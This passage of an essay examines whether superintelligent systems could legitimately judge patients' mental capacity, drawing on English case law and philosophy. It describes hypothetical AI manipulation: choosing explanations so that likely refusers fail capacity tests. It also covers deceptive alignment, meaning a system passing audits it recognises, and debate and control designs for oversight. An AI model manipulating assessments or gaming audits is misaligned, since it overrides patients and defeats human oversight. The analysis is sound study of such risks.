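The claim about independence is too strong. A doctor treating an unconscious man has to judge his capacity and decide for him, and hardly anyone would call that finding illegitimate. Independence matters when the finding is open to real dispute and there is time for somebody else to assess the person. Mrs Marsh's case meets both conditions, so even this weaker claim raises a problem.

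The argument that a sufficiently accurate assessor need not be independent risks what the philosopher David Estlund called the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone has the right to rule because they know best. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses this idea to warn against such reasoning. A system could be right about every patient and still have no authority to take decisions away from them.

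Rost finds the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority more promising. In Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have. They don't need to understand how it reaches its conclusions, but they must be able to judge its record.

It would be hard to judge an assessor's record on capacity, because for most patients no later event reveals whether they had it. A woman who refuses an operation and dies may or may not have had capacity, and her death doesn't show which. A superintelligent system could build a record on the minority of cases where the answer does come out, but people would have to take its other findings on trust. Independence is valuable because assessors so often need that trust. If later events showed who had capacity, hospitals could let surgeons assess their own patients and count the mistakes.

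### Whether people are too unreliable

The weakest claim in the argument is probably that only superintelligent systems could assess capacity reliably. To have capacity, Mrs Marsh only has to follow the main facts about her foot and weigh them in some recognisable way, which most adults can do. She doesn't have to choose well. The criteria are public, and people of ordinary ability apply them every day. Marson's five doctors almost always agreed about healthy older people.

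They agreed far less often about people with mild Alzheimer's disease, so the claim is more plausible for borderline patients. Even there, it isn't clear how much of the disagreement greater intelligence would remove. Some of it comes from missing information, and a system that had read fifty years of Mrs Marsh's letters might understand her refusal better than any visiting psychiatrist. But some of it comes from the law, which doesn't specify how much Terence, the young man with anorexia, had to care about his own death to have capacity. A system that set an exact threshold would be making a rule rather than discovering a fact about Terence, and Parliament could make that rule without the system's help.

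A better argument that only superintelligent systems could assess capacity reliably is that the standard for reliability can rise when a better method appears. Good doctors once diagnosed broken bones by touch, but a doctor who relied on touch today, with an X-ray machine available, would be careless. Human assessors might come to look careless in the same way. This is a good reason to use the better method, but it doesn't justify letting whoever has that method also make the decision that follows the assessment.

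### Wikler's question

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles ordinary adults to restrict the freedom of people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good. If better reasoning entitles them to do so, it would also entitle far more capable beings to restrict the freedom of ordinary adults. He returned to the problem thirty years later, in a chapter whose subtitle asks whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability.

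One possible answer is that ability matters only up to a threshold. Someone who can follow a tenancy agreement is entitled to sign it, and a law professor has no greater right to sign hers. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, similarly argues that paternalism is sometimes justified when a person falls below some level of competence and interference would prevent serious enough mistakes, but that nobody may interfere with a quite competent person merely because he is even better at deciding. A superintelligent system could prevent serious mistakes by almost anyone, but this would not put anyone below the threshold.

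Wikler saw a difficulty with this answer. How much ability a person needs depends on how hard the tasks of ordinary life are, and we largely create those tasks. A man who manages his affairs well in a village may be unable to do so in a city where every contract is forty pages long. If far abler beings built arrangements too complex for ordinary humans, ordinary adults could lose capacity without any change in their minds. The fair response would be to demand simpler arrangements before accepting any finding of incapacity, but these might disadvantage the abler beings, who would be in a position to refuse.

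A superintelligent system would also upset an assumption behind liberal thinking about adults. In *The Child in the Moral Order*, Schrag (1977) observed that philosophers since Locke and Kant have assumed that adults differ far less from one another than they do from children. That may well be true, but a superintelligent system might be further above adults than adults are above children.

Cofnas (2020) argues that coercive paternalism towards less intelligent people is sometimes appropriate. If a difference in intelligence can justify coercion by itself, then once much more intelligent systems existed, the justification would seem to extend to people of average or higher intelligence too. Critics could treat this implication as a reason to reject Cofnas's view, though its defenders could see it as a reason to welcome such systems.

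Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, gives a reason to reject it. Respecting someone's autonomy means recognising that she has as much authority over her own life as anyone else has over theirs, even if she isn't the best judge of her interests. He adds that many apparently normal adults would fail a very demanding test for independence. However, he allows a possible exception where the consequences would be catastrophic. That exception is rare now because humans foresee few catastrophes in other people's private choices, but it could become routine if a superintelligent system foresaw a great many, as it might.

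Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a related case in which a liberal democracy offers everyone safe genetic enhancement, but many people refuse it out of irrational distrust and fall far behind the rest in health and intelligence. He thinks that officials who treated the refusers as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic, and that both groups could keep the same civil liberties. He also considers the reply that this equality would not last, because the abler group would sooner or later dominate the other. Franklin-Hall's principle doesn't answer that prediction, because people could have every right to make their own decisions and still lose the power to defend that right.

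### A choice that nobody fully understands

The best argument that humans could not judge capacity reliably is that they might not understand the choices being made. Suppose Mrs Marsh's hospital offers her a new treatment that would regrow the tissue in her foot. The system that designed it can predict its effects over twenty years, through thousands of interactions that no human could follow. Under the Mental Capacity Act, the information relevant to a decision includes its reasonably foreseeable consequences. If this meant everything the system could foresee, Mrs Marsh would fail the test, and so would her surgeon, her daughter and any judge. No human would then be fit to decide for her, and the decision would pass to the system by default.

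English judges have a rule that prevents this. In *LBL v RYJ* (2010), Mrs Justice Macur held that a person needs to understand the "salient details" of a decision, but not always the peripheral ones. When JB refused to let surgeons amputate her leg, Mr Justice Peter Jackson required only the broad, general understanding expected of the public, and noted that even her doctors wouldn't claim to understand everything. People consent to general anaesthetics although scientists still can't fully explain how the drugs work. Mrs Marsh would need to know, say, that the treatment will probably save her foot, that it takes a year, and that it kills one patient in twenty.

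The rule works because people can understand a consequence without understanding why it will happen. A chess player can understand that a move loses when a computer shows it does, even if he can't see why. The rule might fail for a consequence that nobody could describe. Suppose the treatment would change what Mrs Marsh enjoys in ways we have no words for. She could still understand that and decide whether to risk it, somewhat as people do before having their first child.

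The English requirement of an impairment is a further barrier to finding that someone lacks capacity, because a healthy mind doesn't become impaired when a more powerful one exists. The people at risk would be those with a diagnosis. If Mrs Marsh had early dementia and couldn't follow the twenty-year predictions, a careless assessor might blame the dementia, but it wouldn't be the reason if no healthy person could follow them either.

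Limiting the information would lead some people to make disastrous choices that the system had foreseen. But when nobody can understand a danger, a regulator can withdraw the treatment from everybody without finding anyone incapable, as regulators now do with unsafe drugs.

The more serious problem is who picks the salient details. Mrs Marsh can't check the figure of one in twenty, so she has to trust whoever supplied it. If the system also leaves out that the treatment would make her helpless for most of the year, she could show a perfect understanding of everything except the fact that she, having nursed her husband, would care about most. Which details are salient depends partly on the patient, so she needs the chance to ask her own questions, preferably of a source other than the system that recommends the treatment.

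### When the explainer also sets the test

Suppose one system explains Mrs Marsh's choice to her and then tests whether she has understood it. The system can predict how she will respond to any explanation. One explanation takes ten minutes in the morning and uses a drawing of her foot. Another takes forty minutes at noon, when her painkillers have made her drowsy, and consists mostly of percentages. Both are accurate and complete, but 10% of patients like her fail the test after the short explanation and 70% fail it after the long one.

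Suppose 100 such patients all have the same abilities. The system gives the short explanation to the 50 it predicts will accept its recommendation, and the long one to the 50 it predicts will refuse.

| Patients | Explanation | Found incapable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 expected to accept | Short | 5 |
| 50 expected to refuse | Long | 35 |
| All 100, if treated alike | Short | 10 |

An outside examiner who re-marked the answers would uphold all 40 findings, because those patients really had failed to understand. But 30 of the findings would not have occurred if everyone had heard the short explanation. In those cases the system caused the incapacity it accurately reported, and a second assessor who looked only at the test would not discover this.

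Humans do this too, as the cases of KK and Ms B showed. But a surgeon who explains badly is usually in a hurry, whereas a superintelligent system could explain badly only to patients who are likely to refuse. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training a system to get recommended treatments carried out could favour explanations that cause those patients to fail the assessment.

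A hospital that wanted to get rid of a difficult patient could also manipulate the assessment in the opposite direction, by having a system coach her until she gave the right answers, whether or not she understood them.

English law already provides part of the remedy by requiring that people be helped to decide before they are found incapable. If an excellent explanation is available, failing to understand a poor one shouldn't count against someone. Superintelligent systems might then reduce the number of people who lack capacity, since many would understand a good enough explanation.

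Having one system explain and another test would also help, as would judging the explainer only by how many people understand, whatever they then choose. An auditor could check for bias by giving a randomly chosen explanation to a random sample of likely refusers. In the example, about 40% of them would fail the test, compared with 70% of those whose explanation the system chose. Comparing refusers with accepters would be less informative, because in real life the two groups may differ in ability.

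### Whether the assessor must also be the decider

A system that is good at assessing capacity doesn't also have to make the decision. It might find that Mrs Marsh lacks capacity and leave the choice to her daughter, as an American doctor might. Or one system might assess her while another, from a different developer, treated her.

Rost gives a reason to doubt that such a division would last. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending, but did not let it determine a sentence. That works as long as judges can form their own view. Rost questions whether it would work if the adviser were vastly more capable than the person it advised. If Mrs Marsh's daughter learned that the system was nearly always right and followed its advice every time, the system would be deciding for her mother, although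 nobody had appointed it to. Counting how often relatives depart from the advice could help detect this, but a low number might also mean that the advice was good.

Rost's main argument is that oversight fails all at once when the gap in ability is large enough. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question it and a government can replace its governor, so one check makes up for the weakness of another. These checks all require overseers who can tell whether the institution is doing its job, so they fail together if overseers can't. The same would be true of an assessor. If no reviewer could tell a sound finding from an unsound one, Mrs Marsh would have nowhere useful to appeal, even if the assessor were a separate system with no stake in her treatment, no part in the recommendation, an outside appointment and its own access to her.

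This problem seems less serious for capacity assessments than for the kinds of government Rost has in mind. Few people can work out what a change in economic policy did, but most of the evidence about Mrs Marsh's capacity comes from talking to her, which a human reviewer can do.

Rost also considers only a single superintelligent authority, and says that having several systems check one another would change the analysis but doesn't examine how. Present-day models make correlated errors, which is a reason for caution about relying on such checks. If superintelligent systems had interests at all, they might also share an interest in having systems make more of the decisions. A separate assessor could then have no stake in Mrs Marsh's operation but still have a stake in findings of incapacity generally.

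So the same systems wouldn't inevitably both assess and decide, and the argument doesn't prove that no finding could be legitimate. It could still be right about a particular hospital if people there stopped judging for themselves.

### Six designs

| Design | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A rival system assesses but can never decide | The assessor gains no power over the patient | It may share the first system's errors |
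| Systems gather evidence for a human panel | People answer for the finding | Slow, and a selection of evidence can steer the panel |
| Auditors test the system on cases with known answers | A measured error rate | Few borderline cases have known answers |
| Two systems debate before human judges | Each side has a reason to expose the other's weak points | Judges may reward persuasion, or share a bias |
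| A system can confirm capacity but never deny it | The system alone cannot take a decision away | It does nothing for incapable patients whom people overlook |
| Nobody makes findings of incapacity | No wrongful findings | No protection for people who cannot decide |

A human panel would work best if its members met Mrs Marsh and wrote down their own views of her capacity before seeing what the systems had gathered. They could then compare the evidence with those views. This takes time, so it is better suited to a decision about an amputation than to one about a bath.

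#### Audits

An audit needs cases where the answer is known, such as healthy volunteers or a patient like Mr Jackson, whose capacity became obvious once he had a sign-language interpreter. A system that made no mistakes on 300 such cases would very probably have a true error rate below 1% on cases of that kind, since a system with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. But most known cases are easy, so the audit would provide little evidence that the system could assess Terence correctly.

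A system might also recognise the audit. Rost describes the worry that AI researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during evaluation and pursues other goals afterwards. An audit can still work when the system recognises many of the test cases. Suppose a system errs on 20% of real cases, but recognises 90% of 300 test cases and answers those perfectly. It mistakes the other 30 for real cases, and its chance of getting them all right is about 0.1%. If it recognises 99% of the tests, only three are left and it passes about half the time. Making test cases look like ordinary ones is therefore worth a lot of effort.

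#### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a system take opposite sides of a question and argue in turn before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would tend to win even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. In Mrs Marsh's case, one copy would argue that she can weigh the danger and the other that she can't. Both could quote from a recording of her interview, so if one quoted her selectively, the other could play what she said next.

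Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short written arguments for opposing answers did not help people with hard questions about a text they had little time to read. Longer debates have done better. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy.

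Other results suggest where debate would help less. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore help a judge more with finding out what Mrs Marsh said than with deciding how much weight to give it. In an experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) on claims about COVID-19, debate again beat a single adviser overall, but it helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics. A judge who already finds refusals alarming might be similarly hard to persuade.

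All these experiments used questions with known answers, and none of the debaters was close to superintelligent. Another problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described on the Alignment Forum in 2020, is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater may know the argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. This seems less likely in a dispute about an hour's conversation with a patient than in one about her treatment over twenty years.

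#### Confirming capacity, or making no findings

The last two designs give up some protection to limit the harm an untrustworthy assessor could do. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 patients who refused treatment have capacity. Suppose a system reviews their doctor's 39 findings of incapacity, 20 of which are mistaken, and can only reverse findings. If it is good at this, it reverses 90% of the mistaken findings and 10% of the correct ones.

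| Arrangement | Capable patients overridden | Incapable patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 1 |
| Doctor, then a good confirming system | 2 | About 3 |
| Doctor, then a system that confirms nobody | 20 | 1 |
| Doctor, then a system that confirms everybody | 0 | 20 |
| No findings at all | 0 | 20 |

A malicious system could do worse than any of these by confirming all the mistaken findings of incapacity and none of the correct ones, which would leave 20 capable patients overridden and 20 incapable ones unprotected. Even then, a human would have made every finding.

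Making no findings frees the 20 capable patients whom the doctor overrode but leaves 19 more incapable patients unprotected. If the wrong of overriding a capable person counts as 60 and the harm of leaving an incapable person to decide counts as 40, this is better than the doctor alone. If the harm counts as 90, it is much worse. Someone would still have to decide for unconscious patients. A superintelligent system that could talk Mrs Marsh into the operation would also not need to find her incapable, so this design stops the system from overriding people openly but leaves it free to persuade them.

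On these numbers, it looks better to let a system confirm capacity but never deny it, and this doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the system's reasoning. It does little for people like Mrs MacVicar, whom nobody reassessed because she went along with the plan. A service that presumes capacity to avoid helping people could also use a superintelligent system's certificate to justify doing so.

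If the certificates became common, a bank might start asking older customers for one before letting them move their savings. The law would still presume that Mrs Marsh had capacity, but in practice she would have to prove it. Giving the result only to her, and keeping no record when the system declined to confirm her capacity, would partly protect her, but the bank could still guess the result if she came back without a certificate.
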